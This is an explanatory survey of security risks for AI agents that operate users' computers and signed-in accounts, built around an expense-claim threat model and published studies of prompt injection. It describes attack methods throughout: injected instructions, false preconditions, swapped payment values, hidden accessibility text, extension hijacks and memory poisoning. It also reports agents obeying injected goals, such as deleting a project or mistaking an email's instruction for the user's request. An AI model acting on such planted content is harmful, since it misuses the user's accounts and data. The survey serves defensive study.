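# Security of AI agents that operate a user's computer and accounts, and the research questions that are cheap to study

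## What computer-use agents are and how they can be misled

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen and acts on it with clicks, keystrokes or commands to carry out a user's task. To book a restaurant or tidy a spreadsheet, it uses the same windows, menus and buttons that a person would. This is useful because the agent needs no special connection to each program. Nearly all office software has a screen interface, and some of it has no interface designed for other programs. The same generality creates a security problem, because the agent often works in accounts where the user is already signed in, and much of what it reads was written by strangers.

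### From a developers' preview to always-on agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), reports that the model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on full operating systems, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. The company called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and the model had trouble with scrolling and dragging. *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), published the same day by the programmer Simon Willison, explains that developers, rather than Anthropic, supplied the computer and sent the model pictures of its screen.

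OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a web agent for its Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which worked on its own computer. That October Google released a separate Gemini 2.5 model for controlling browsers, and OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with an agent inside it. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that Atlas would close on 9 August 2026 and that its agentic browsing would move into the ChatGPT desktop app.

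In 2026 the agents moved onto users' own machines. On 23 March, Anthropic released a research preview that let Claude point, click and open files on a subscriber's computer (*Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). On 24 June, Google built control of browsers, phones and desktops into its main Gemini 3.5 Flash model (Quiros, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026). ChatGPT Work, which can use local files and operate a computer in the background, followed on 9 July. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September and Dots, a set of always-on agents that run on it, on 29 September. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes agents that pursue a goal without step-by-step direction and look for useful work when nobody has given them any. Meta had released a comparable personal agent, Muse, three weeks before Dots.

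Computer-use agents have improved a great deal in two years. SiliconSnark's *Computer-Use Agents, Explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified in March 2026, above the listed human baseline of 72.4%. Developers have since moved to OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on this benchmark at roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. These scores include partial credit and cover only tasks that run offline, so they aren't comparable to the older human baseline. Newer models were already in use by late November 2026, when the examples in OpenAI's developer documentation named GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

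In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) judged in September that computer use by AI agents was still not a mainstream part of how most people work on a computer. Many people now deciding whether to trust such an agent will be making that decision for the first time, about a product that can already work unsupervised for long periods.

### The working loop

These products run on a simple loop, which OpenAI describes in its developer documentation. A program sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions. The program carries them out on the computer and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. To type a word into a search box, for instance, the model might return a left click 405 pixels across and 157 down, followed by the text to type. The only available actions are click, double-click, drag,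 move, scroll, press a key, type, wait, and take a screenshot.

The model acts on the machine only through an ordinary program, which can refuse an action, ask the user about it or end the run.

Products differ in what they give the model. Some add the text of a web page with a list of its controls, each with a role and a label, such as "button, Create badge". Some read the accessibility tree, the structured description of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for screen readers. Neowin's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model outperforms leading alternatives on multiple AI benchmarks* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 model received the page's current address along with each screenshot. With structured text, the model doesn't have to guess what a small icon means, but the text may also contain words that a person looking at the screen wouldn't see.

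The model's output also varies. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write short scripts instead of returning single clicks. One script can combine several actions, repeat them, or choose between them depending on what it finds. Scripts are faster, and they let more happen between looks at the screen. OpenAI's sample includes an instruction to check the screen after a short group of actions, which is sensible, but the model still decides how large the group is.

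According to OpenAI, the Operator model considers past screenshots and its earlier actions as well as the current screenshot. A sentence that the agent read on a web page early in a task can therefore still affect what it does much later, in a different application.

### Three places an agent can run

The same loop can drive very different machines, and the choice of machine settles most of what a mistake or an attack could reach.

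| Where the agent works | Files | Sign-ins | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote computer run by the vendor | Files the user uploads, and those in connected services | Sites the user signs in to on that computer, and connected services | Programs on the remote computer, and connected services |
| The user's own browser | Whatever web applications hold, such as attachments and cloud documents | Every site where the browser is still signed in | Web applications |
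| The user's own desktop | Any file that an approved application can open | Any account open in an approved application | Approved applications, and whatever they can launch |

A remote computer is safer mainly because it starts out empty, but the user gives it access to accounts by signing in. ChatGPT agent pauses at a sign-in page and hands over control of its virtual browser, so that the user types the password there and not in the chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises people to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions, since they can otherwise stay signed in after the task ends. Connected services give an agent access to much more. The always-on agents that Riley described each have a cloud computer, but they can also use more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, work on the owner's laptop. When they look for work without being asked, their access to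 connected apps is read-only.

An agent in the user's browser, by contrast, starts with access to every account that the browser has open. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other applications and the file system. These limits kept it away from the user's disk, but for someone who keeps mail, documents and banking on the web, the accounts may be more sensitive than the disk.

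The desktop arrangement exposes the most. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that no sandbox (a sealed-off area that contains a program's effects) separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude asks before it uses each application, and its screenshots can capture anything visible there, including other people's private information. Approving a single application can give Claude broad access. In its documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic warns that access to a terminal amounts to access to the system's command line, and that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file. In a March 2025 addition to its *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that a successful attack would have a greater impact on a local operating system.

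Current products mix these arrangements, so a user can no longer tell from a product's name which one applies and has to check where each task, and sometimes each step, will run. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists three separate plugins for the ChatGPT desktop app: one for desktop applications, one for a built-in browser, and one for the user's regular Chrome with its existing sign-ins. Claude Cowork chooses its own method, trying a direct connection to a service first, then a browser, and operating the screen only when neither will work. It runs code on Anthropic's servers and accesses local files through the desktop app.

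### Why a signed-in agent needs no password

Three kinds of credential matter here: passwords, session cookies and access tokens. A password is a secret that the user types to prove who they are. So that the user doesn't have to retype it on every page, the website gives the browser a session cookie after sign-in. The cookie is a string of characters that the browser sends with each later request, and the site treats any request that carries it as the user's own. An access token serves a similar purpose between programs. When someone connects a mailbox to an assistant, the mail provider issues a token that permits certain operations, perhaps reading messages but not sending them, and the assistant never receives the password.

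Hiding passwords from an agent protects the passwords but does little to protect accounts that are already logged in. The Atlas agent could not read saved passwords or use autofill, according to the help page that Willison quotes. It needed neither on a site where the user was logged in, because the browser sent the same cookie whether the person or the agent had clicked. The site had no easy way to tell them apart. Some sites ask for the password again before a payment or a change of security settings, but few ask before the user sends a message, shares a document or empties a folder.

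Atlas had a logged-out mode in which the agent used no existing cookies and so arrived at each site as an anonymous visitor, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. This mode suits researching a holiday, but not a task that needs the user's own inbox.

### Instructions inside the content

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it do something the user did not ask for. It is called indirect because the attacker does not type the instructions into the chat. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away information. The attacker does not need access to the agent or the user's machine, and only has to leave text where the agent will read it.

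In a harmless example from the system card for Operator, a user asks the agent to check their email, and one message addresses the agent by name and directs it to complete a survey the user never mentioned. In this run, Operator stopped and asked whether to go ahead, as OpenAI wanted, but its question described the survey as something the user had requested. The tester may have sent the message from the same account, which would make the error more excusable, but Operator still mistook an instruction in an email for a request from the user. Across 31 test scenarios that had misled earlier versions, the finished model was still susceptible in 23%.

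The confusion arises because the developer's rules, the user's request, the pages visited and the results of earlier actions all enter the language model as one long input, and the model produces its next action from the whole of it. Developers label the source of each part, and OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. But the labels are part of the same input, and training makes a model likely to follow them without guaranteeing it. Databases once had a related flaw, where text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed this reliably by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they read the text and work out what to do in the same operation.

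Screenshots make it harder for the model to tell who wrote what. A single image may contain the user's half-written reply, an advertisement, a stranger's comment and a genuine warning from the operating system. The image can be labeled as a screenshot, but the model still has to use layout and wording to infer who wrote each line, and outsiders partly control both.

An agent cannot solve this by ignoring every instruction it reads, because ordinary tasks often involve following instructions. For example, a form may specify a date format, or a colleague's email may list the errands the user wants done. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on what the user meant, which the agent can't determine from the instruction alone. This is why OpenAI advises against requests as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make almost any instruction in the inbox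 look like part of the task.

### Why a click is hard to judge

One defense against a fooled model is to check its actions before they take effect. When an agent connects directly to a mail service, its request typically names the operation, the recipient and the text, so a simple rule can hold it for approval. A click specifies only a button and a screen position, so "left click at 405, 157" might open a menu, send a message or delete an account. A rule that tells the agent to ask before any consequential action (one that changes something outside the agent or discloses data) therefore works only if something first identifies what is under the pointer.

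That requires either the screenshot, which another model then has to interpret, or the page's own description of the control, which was written by whoever built the page. The page can also change between the screenshot and the click. OpenAI's sample code for developers handles this by looking up the permitted control's position again immediately before clicking, and stopping if the control has moved. The sample can do this because it permits clicks on exactly one control, on a page its author wrote, whereas an agent on the open web has no list of permitted controls.

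A click in one application can also affect another. Anthropic warns that clicking a link in an email application can open Chrome even if the user has never given Claude permission to use Chrome. The company can stop Claude from seeing the new window but cannot stop the link from opening. An agent can also disclose information without clicking "Send", because a web page can read what is typed into a field before the form is submitted. OpenAI's guidance to developers therefore counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it.

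## Listing what an agent can reach and where others can interfere

A threat model is a written list of the ways someone could make a system do harm. For a computer-use agent, it can fit on one page. It covers what the agent can read, what it can change, who else can put content or software where the agent may encounter it, and which outcomes are irreversible.

It helps to write the list for one particular job. For example, an employee might come back from a work trip and ask an agent to collect the receipts from their email and file an expense claim. Vendors intend agents to do this kind of work. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), which covers the August 2026 release of Anthropic's browser extension, shows the extension working through open invoices and an expenses spreadsheet. The employee's agent runs in their own browser, where the mailbox and the employer's expense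 system are both open.

### Starting with the accounts

The list of what the agent can read should cover everything in the accounts, which is usually far more than the task needs. The expense claim needs perhaps a dozen receipts, but the mailbox may hold years of letters, payslips and medical appointments. It also receives password-reset links for other sites, so anyone who can read it can often take over those accounts too. The expense system shows earlier claims and perhaps the bank account the employer pays into. The list should also include any other site where the browser is still signed in.

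The agent's power to change things is just as wide. It can send and delete mail and alter settings such as automatic forwarding. In the expense system, it can submit a claim and possibly edit the bank details. The employee did ask it to submit the claim, which is a consequential action, but the agent has the other powers only because the browser is signed in.

Other people can also put content where the agent will read it. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs showed that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post could make five AI browsers act against their users, without the victim clicking anything, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. In the expense claim, the receipts are themselves untrusted content, because they come from hotels, airlines and taxi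 firms, often as attachments that the employee has never read closely. If the agent were told to ignore mail from outside the company, it would have no receipts to submit.

Software can also interfere, above all the other extensions in the same browser.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Two older warnings help to order this list. Norm Hardy described one in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose where it saved debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that it was using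 its own permission for somebody else's purpose.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission, so that a user could name only files they were already entitled to write. Computer-use agents don't work this way. A sentence in a hotel's email carries no permission, but if the agent acts on it, it does so with the employee's full rights. A useful question for each line of the list is therefore who besides the user could cause the agent to use that access.

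Simon Willison warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Many useful agents have all three, because people add features one at a time and each seems reasonable. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison repeats an example from the browser maker Brave, in which someone signed in to their bank or email could lose money or private data just by asking an AI browser to summarize a Reddit post.

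The expense claim also has all three. The employee can't remove the untrusted content, because the task requires the receipts, but could limit the private data the agent can reach by moving the receipts into a separate folder or account. The way out is harder to close, because a browser agent can send data to a stranger by email, by opening a web address, or by typing into a form.

Willison's warning is about theft, but an agent can also do serious damage without disclosing anything. To delete the mailbox, it needs only an instruction and the authority to carry it out, not private data or a route to the outside. A threat model needs Hardy's question as well as Willison's warning, because only Hardy's question covers this case.

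### Two published classifications

Checklists from the research literature can show what your own list has missed. Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (July 2025) tested OpenAI's Operator and several unnamed agents, then sorted the risks into seven classes in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. For *JARVIS or Ultron?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) screened more than 700 papers, kept 124, and divided the threats into eight intrinsic ones, which arise from the agent itself, and eight extrinsic ones, which an attacker or a malicious user causes.

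The table sets the seven Microsoft classes beside their nearest counterparts in the survey.

| Class in Jones and colleagues | What happens | Nearest category in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive interfaces and mistaken perception | The agent clicks something that is not what it seemed, or that changed after the screenshot | Adversarial attack; difficulty understanding the interface |
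| Remote code execution | A series of harmless-looking steps ends with an attacker's code running on the machine | System sabotage, in part |
| Exposed reasoning | The agent's intermediate reasoning leaks its plans or its guesses about the user | No close match |
| Bypassed human approval | The agent skips a confirmation, or treats a risky action as a routine one | No close match |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content on a page or in a file redirects the agent | Prompt injection |
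| Unclear identity and excessive delegation | The agent acts with the user's full rights, and records do not show which of them acted | No close match |
| Harmful content and inference | The agent spreads false information or enters private data in the wrong field | Hallucination and misalignment, in part |

Both groups treat prompt injection as a separate category and the agent's view of the screen as a weak point. Both also discuss delay. Chen and colleagues class slow responses as an intrinsic fault that matters in settings such as financial trading, while Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the time between the screenshot and the click. The line between intrinsic and extrinsic problems is blurry because attackers can exploit an agent's intrinsic weaknesses. For example, if an agent tends to misread crowded receipts, someone can create a receipt designed to make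 it misread.

The survey is stronger on failures that need no attacker. Its intrinsic list includes actions in the wrong order, invented facts, an overloaded context, badly formed calls to other programs and breaches of social norms, any of which could spoil an honest expense claim. It also covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted during training, and users who turn an agent against websites. These fit poorly into the Microsoft classes.

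The survey's gaps matter more for the expense claim. The survey has no separate category for an agent that skips a confirmation, or for one that acts under the user's identity. The expense system records the agent's click on "Submit" as the employee's own, so if the claim is false, the employee may have trouble showing who made it.

Neither classification has a class for other software in the user's browser. Jones and colleagues assume a remote attacker who can supply web pages, files and misleading screen elements but cannot compromise the agent's platform. This is a reasonable way to limit a study, but it excludes weaknesses that researchers disclosed in 2026. Neither classification gives the likelihood of any of these failures, so both are more useful for finding entries missing from a list than for ranking them.

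### Sites that browsers normally keep apart

Browsers protect signed-in sites from one another through the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. It stops a script on one site from reading or changing what another site displays, even when one page embeds the other in a frame. This helps protect a user who has an untrusted page open alongside their bank's site. But an agent that can read and type into both pages may copy data from one to the other.

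In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) assumed that some prompt injections will succeed and examined what the surrounding software would still prevent. The two University of Washington researchers built harmless test pages on separate domains and questioned the agents in seven products about them in January and February 2026.

Four products let the agent read content that a page had embedded from another site: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. All four could also type into pages. The researchers completed the theft only on Atlas, where the outer page took data from the embedded one, and an embedded page, which could be an advertisement, took data from the page around it. The other three met the preconditions for the attack, and only the model's refusal to follow the simple instructions on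 the test pages protected the user. The researchers did not try more persuasive instructions.

The researchers also found that Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the user had typed into a field showing only dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside web pages, which the researchers considered the most dangerous ability. Brave's Leo, Firefox's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge did not read embedded pages or fill in forms, which made them safer but less capable. But Copilot read across open tabs from different sites without asking, while other products that could do this mostly asked first.

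Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection. That objection is partly fair, since in the basic test of whether an agent would obey a page, the user asked it to do so. But it doesn't address the point about design, because the researchers were asking what would happen after an injection had worked. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The university also says there is no clear way to remove the problem while keeping the browsers' abilities. Neither the paper nor the university reports a fix.

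The security firm Trail of Bits recommends applying the same-origin policy to the agent as well. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft and confusion between sessions in several products. It doesn't name them because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In the expense claim example, the policy could stop the agent from copying a total from the mailbox to the expense system, which the employee wants, because the two are different sites. It could still let the agent forward a private letter to a stranger, since that may happen entirely within the mail site.

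*SPIDES* (2026) makes the same objection with a test case on an imitation social network, in which the sender of a direct message tries to get the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile are on the same site, so a rule based on sites would not flag the copying. A threat model should therefore record who can see the data at its destination, as well as which site it goes to.

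### Extensions that give the agent orders

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature such as ad blocking, and many have permission to read and alter the pages a user visits. A rogue extension is dangerous in any browser, but an agent makes it more dangerous by giving it abilities it would otherwise lack.

Manifold Security found such a weakness in Claude for Chrome, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in July after confirming the cause in the current release. The agent treated a click generated by a script on Anthropic's website as if the user had made it. Another extension with access to that site could therefore start one of nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The user still had to approve the task in the default mode, but it ran at once in the mode called "Act without asking". Manifold rated the flaw's severity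 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

Part of the problem was already known. In late April the security firm LayerX had reported a broader flaw, ClaudeBleed, which it called a confused-deputy problem, and in May Anthropic limited outside callers to the preset tasks. That stopped them from supplying their own instructions but did not fix the false click, which Manifold reported on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying that the earlier one covered the underlying issue and "remains open pending a complete fix". There was no patch as of 14 July. The flaw was in the extension and affected all three Claude models that the side panel offered, so choosing a better model would not have helped.

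In September the endpoint security company Forever Security described a wider pattern it called BragJack. AI browsers typically accept commands from one trusted page on the vendor's site, and an extension with two common permissions could take over that page. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) lists the effects by product. In Chrome the extension could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. In Comet it could read local files and direct the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome it could direct the agent but not read files.

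Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are not in the public catalog of vulnerabilities and rest on Forever Security's own account, though the company says it received a bounty for each of the five products. It reported no real attacks.

The same company's next disclosure described how a browser extension could make Claude run code on the user's computer. The attack used Dispatch, a Claude feature for sending tasks from a phone to the Claude program on a computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on the Claude website, where an extension could submit them. Claude asked for approval, but its questions appeared in the page that the extension controlled, so the extension could answer them. The list should therefore include each approval step, where its question appears,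 and what besides the user can answer it.

According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic accepted the report in May as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally. In October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November the flaw was still open. Dispatch was closed to new users by then, but some existing subscribers could keep using it "for now", according to the help page. The researchers add that someone who uses one personal account at home and at work, with Dispatch on, could expose the work laptop to an extension on the home computer, though they did not test this. An employee filing a claim from a work machine would still do well to check which other devices share the account.

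### What the agent remembers

Many agents save earlier conversations or summaries of them, and this memory can mix sources that the browser keeps separate. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test pages each named an animal that an invented person, Alice, liked. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven of these animals, drawing on past conversations and pages. The researchers note that a malicious site could have added a false entry just by being read, without injecting any instructions. In a more harmful case they suggest, an agent reads a fake bank page and later gives the user its phone number as the real bank's.

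They inferred this risk from how the memory behaved and did not carry out the attack. It is plausible because a summary can omit where a fact came from. An agent that recognizes a page as suspicious while viewing it may have no such clue when it uses the remembered fact a month later. Instructions can persist in memory in the same way, and Chen and colleagues list the planting of false memories among their extrinsic threats, alongside the extraction of private ones. For an employee who files a claim every month, the agent could pick up a wrong payment contact in March and still be using it in June.

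### The list for one expense claim

The employee's threat model might look like this. It assumes the worst case for each kind of access, and the last column depends partly on how quickly someone notices.

| Access | Possible interference | Worst outcome | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole mailbox | Instructions in a receipt or any other message; a rogue extension | Private mail or a password-reset link reaches a stranger | No. A new password can secure an account, but the stranger still has the mail |
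| Send mail | Instructions in content | Private data, or a false request in the employee's name, goes out | No. A correction can follow, but the recipient may already have acted |
| Delete mail or change its settings | Instructions in content; an honest mistake | Records disappear, or a forwarding rule copies future mail to someone else | Partly. Many services keep deleted mail for a time, but nobody can recall what has been forwarded |
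| Submit the claim | A forged receipt; a misread amount | The employee appears to have made a false claim | Usually, until the employer pays |
| Edit bank details | Instructions in content; a rogue extension | The payment goes to another person | Sometimes, if the employer or bank acts quickly |
| Use other signed-in sites | A page that gets the agent to carry data or actions across | Disclosure, purchases or changes on a site unrelated to the task | Depends on the site |
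| Keep memories between tasks | False facts from earlier pages | Later claims use the wrong details | Partly. Deleting the memory does not correct the claims already filed |
| Run programs through a linked desktop agent | A rogue extension in the browser | Someone copies files or installs hidden software | No. A clean reinstallation does not bring back stolen files |

Most of the irreversible actions on the list come from access that the task does not require. To prepare the claim, the agent has to read a dozen receipts and fill in one form. It doesn't need to send mail, change settings, visit the employee's other accounts or reach the desktop. It may not even need to submit the form. If it stops at a saved draft, it has still done nearly all of the tedious work, and the employee can check the amounts and bank details before submitting.

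## Attacks hidden in what the agent reads

Strangers' content can reach the agent through the places on the employee's list. Most published attacks try to divert the agent to a different goal, present a harmful step as necessary for the user's task, or swap a value that the task needs. Some of these attacks are much easier to notice than others.

### Three aims

The most obvious kind of attack diverts the agent from the user's request to a different task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check that a refund has arrived and then move the same amount into savings. Injected text overrides the request, and the agent pays a bill instead. Anyone who looks at the account will see that something went wrong.

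An attacker can use a false requirement to add a step to a task without changing the user's goal. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with content, such as forum comments, that combined genuine installation steps with a harmful one presented as a precondition. The record of the agent's work then shows an extra action and a reason for it, which a user who doesn't know how the software installs may well accept.

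An attacker can swap a value the agent reads, such as an account number or a package name. The agent still pursues the user's goal through the same steps, but it pays the wrong account or installs the wrong package. Seip, Markovinović and Hein built test cases of this kind for *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) while developing an agent that checks such values against trusted sources.

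Swapped values are the hardest to notice because the agent's action still roughly matches what each safeguard checks for. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that an expected payment call can still send money to an unauthorized account, so a rule that permits payments won't stop it. A format check won't either, because an attacker's email address is a valid email address. If the agent asks whether it should pay the invoice, the user will be expecting the question and will probably say yes.

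Often the user doesn't know the right value either, which is why they gave the agent the job. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a software package that prints colored text. The agent finds a package name in a forum post, and the user has nothing to compare it with. In the expense claim, the employee knows their own bank account but may not remember what the taxi cost.

The injected text may not contain an instruction. In another example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a user wants to split the cost of a team dinner with a colleague, and a bogus correction to the total makes the agent transfer the wrong amount. The agent follows only the user's instructions, but it acts on false information.

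Checking that the agent finished its task won't reveal every attack. *The Devil is in the Context* distinguishes attacks that disrupt the user's task from those that preserve it. If an agent sends a report only to an attacker, the supervisor will eventually ask where it is, but if it sends the report to both, nobody has a reason to look further.

### Four studies of older models

Four studies from 2024 and 2025 measured how often such attacks succeeded against agents. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) put clickable boxes on the agent's screen. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) planted instructions in posts on copies of two websites. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) imitated five familiar services and displayed the hostile text where a person could read it. Liao and colleagues connected copies of web services to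 a full Linux desktop, so that a message on the web could lead the agent to damage files on the computer.

| Study | Environment | Cases | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Desktop tasks from OSWorld and web tasks from VisualWebArena | 122 tasks | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps that showed one, on average |
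| Evtimov and colleagues | Copies of GitLab, a site for developing software, and of a forum like Reddit | 84 tests | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agents began the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of tests and finished it in 0% to 17% |
| Cao and colleagues | Imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service | 306 cases | Two Claude models with a full computer; six models, including GPT-5, with only a browser | Agents finished the attacker's task in up to 51% of cases with a full computer and up to 100% with a browser, depending on the service |
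| Liao and colleagues | A Linux desktop with copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service | 864 cases | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Operator | The attacker succeeded in 7.6% of cases against Operator and 66.2% against GPT-4o, with three attempts at each |

These percentages can't be ranked because they measure different things. An attack success rate is normally the share of tests in which the attacker reached their goal, but Zhang and colleagues counted single steps, and clicking their pop-ups did nothing. They also assumed that the attacker knew the user's request, and they put a summary of it in the pop-up. When a language model guessed the request from the screen instead, the rate for an agent that saw only screenshots fell from 93.3% to 53.9%, and on the web tasks from 62.1% to 8.0%. The 86% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to the rate a stranger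 buying an advertisement could expect.

Evtimov and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who could post issues and comments as an ordinary member of the site but could not change the page or see inside the agent. The injected text mostly presented unrelated goals as requirements of the user's task, so an agent asked to comment on an issue might start deleting the whole project as a supposed step towards commenting. Agents often began following the injected instructions but failed to complete the attack, which the researchers called "security through incompetence". OpenAI's o1, the strongest reasoning model in the study, completed the attacks most often.

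Liao and colleagues found the same gap. On their forum, GPT-4o tried to steal local files in 88.3% of the relevant cases but never succeeded. Most of their tests started the agent on the page that contained the injection, so that poor navigation wouldn't hide a weakness. Operator's low rate of 7.6% assumes that a user stops the attack whenever Operator pauses to ask about it. The rate rises to 30.9% if the user is assumed to approve everything.

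An attack's success also depends on what the user asked the agent to do. Cao and colleagues put the same kind of attack in an inbox and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when asked to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when asked to summarize them. Replying already involves writing and sending, so one more message looks like part of the task. Similarly, Liao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often in the chat service, perhaps because agents trusted direct messages more than public comments, or because sending data is normal in a chat.

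### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced every model in the table. The best direct evidence of what changed is a follow-up by Liao and colleagues, which ran newer Claude models from start to finish on 50 of the cases that had worked best against earlier agents. The attacker's success rate was 50% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose largely because the two later models no longer got lost on the way to the injection or halfway through the harmful task, failures that had protected users by accident.

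Claude Opus 4.6 brought the attack success rate back down to 50%, this time for a better reason. It identified the injection as an attack in 25 of the 50 cases and carried on with the user's task, whereas its predecessor had recognized only three. The attack succeeded in the other 25. The researchers chose these cases for their difficulty, so 50% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 would fail in ordinary use, but the results do show that in these cases the model avoided harm only by recognizing the attack.

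*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the newest. The agents worked through a command line, not a desktop, on 40 long tasks such as fixing or deploying software. Over 26,220 runs without added defenses, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. A model's score on a general knowledge test was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks. Every model explicitly refused in 1% of runs or fewer, so users can't count on a warning even when the agent resists an attack.

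Neither study covers GPT-6 Astra or later models, for which developers publish their own attack rates. The older benchmarks are also less informative about newer models than they seem. WASP uses static attacks, which stay the same however the agent responds, and *ceLLMate* (2025) argues that these no longer test a defense well as models learn to resist them. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could complete one of WASP's user tasks, posting a fixed comment on an issue, without reading the description that contained the injection. A model could therefore score well on that task without being robust. The paper's tests replace it with a task where the right comment depends on the description.

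Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the agent's behavior, are a harder test of defenses. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses them against web agents and concludes that developers need to design and evaluate defenses with such attackers in mind.

### Visible text, page structure and images

Attackers can deliver the same message in different ways, each requiring a different degree of access. Visible text requires the least, since anyone who can post a comment, list a product or send an email can supply it. It reaches both agents that read the page's text and agents that look at screenshots. A person watching the screen could also see it, but agents are usually meant to work without anyone watching.

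A page's structure includes text that browsers don't normally display, such as labels for screen readers. Seip and colleagues review earlier work that placed hostile instructions in form fields that people couldn't see and in these labels, from which the instructions passed into the accessibility tree. An agent that works only from screenshots never receives this text. However, the attacker usually needs more control over the page, and Evtimov and colleagues object that some studies assume too much control. Someone who controls the form on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor without fooling an agent.

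Images can carry an attack with no readable words, so a filter that searches for suspicious text has nothing to find. In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues altered the pixels of a web page to make an agent take an action the attacker had chosen. These attacks take more work, though. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier attack based on altered images took thousands of steps of computation to prepare and transferred less well to commercial models, whose internal workings the attacker can't inspect.

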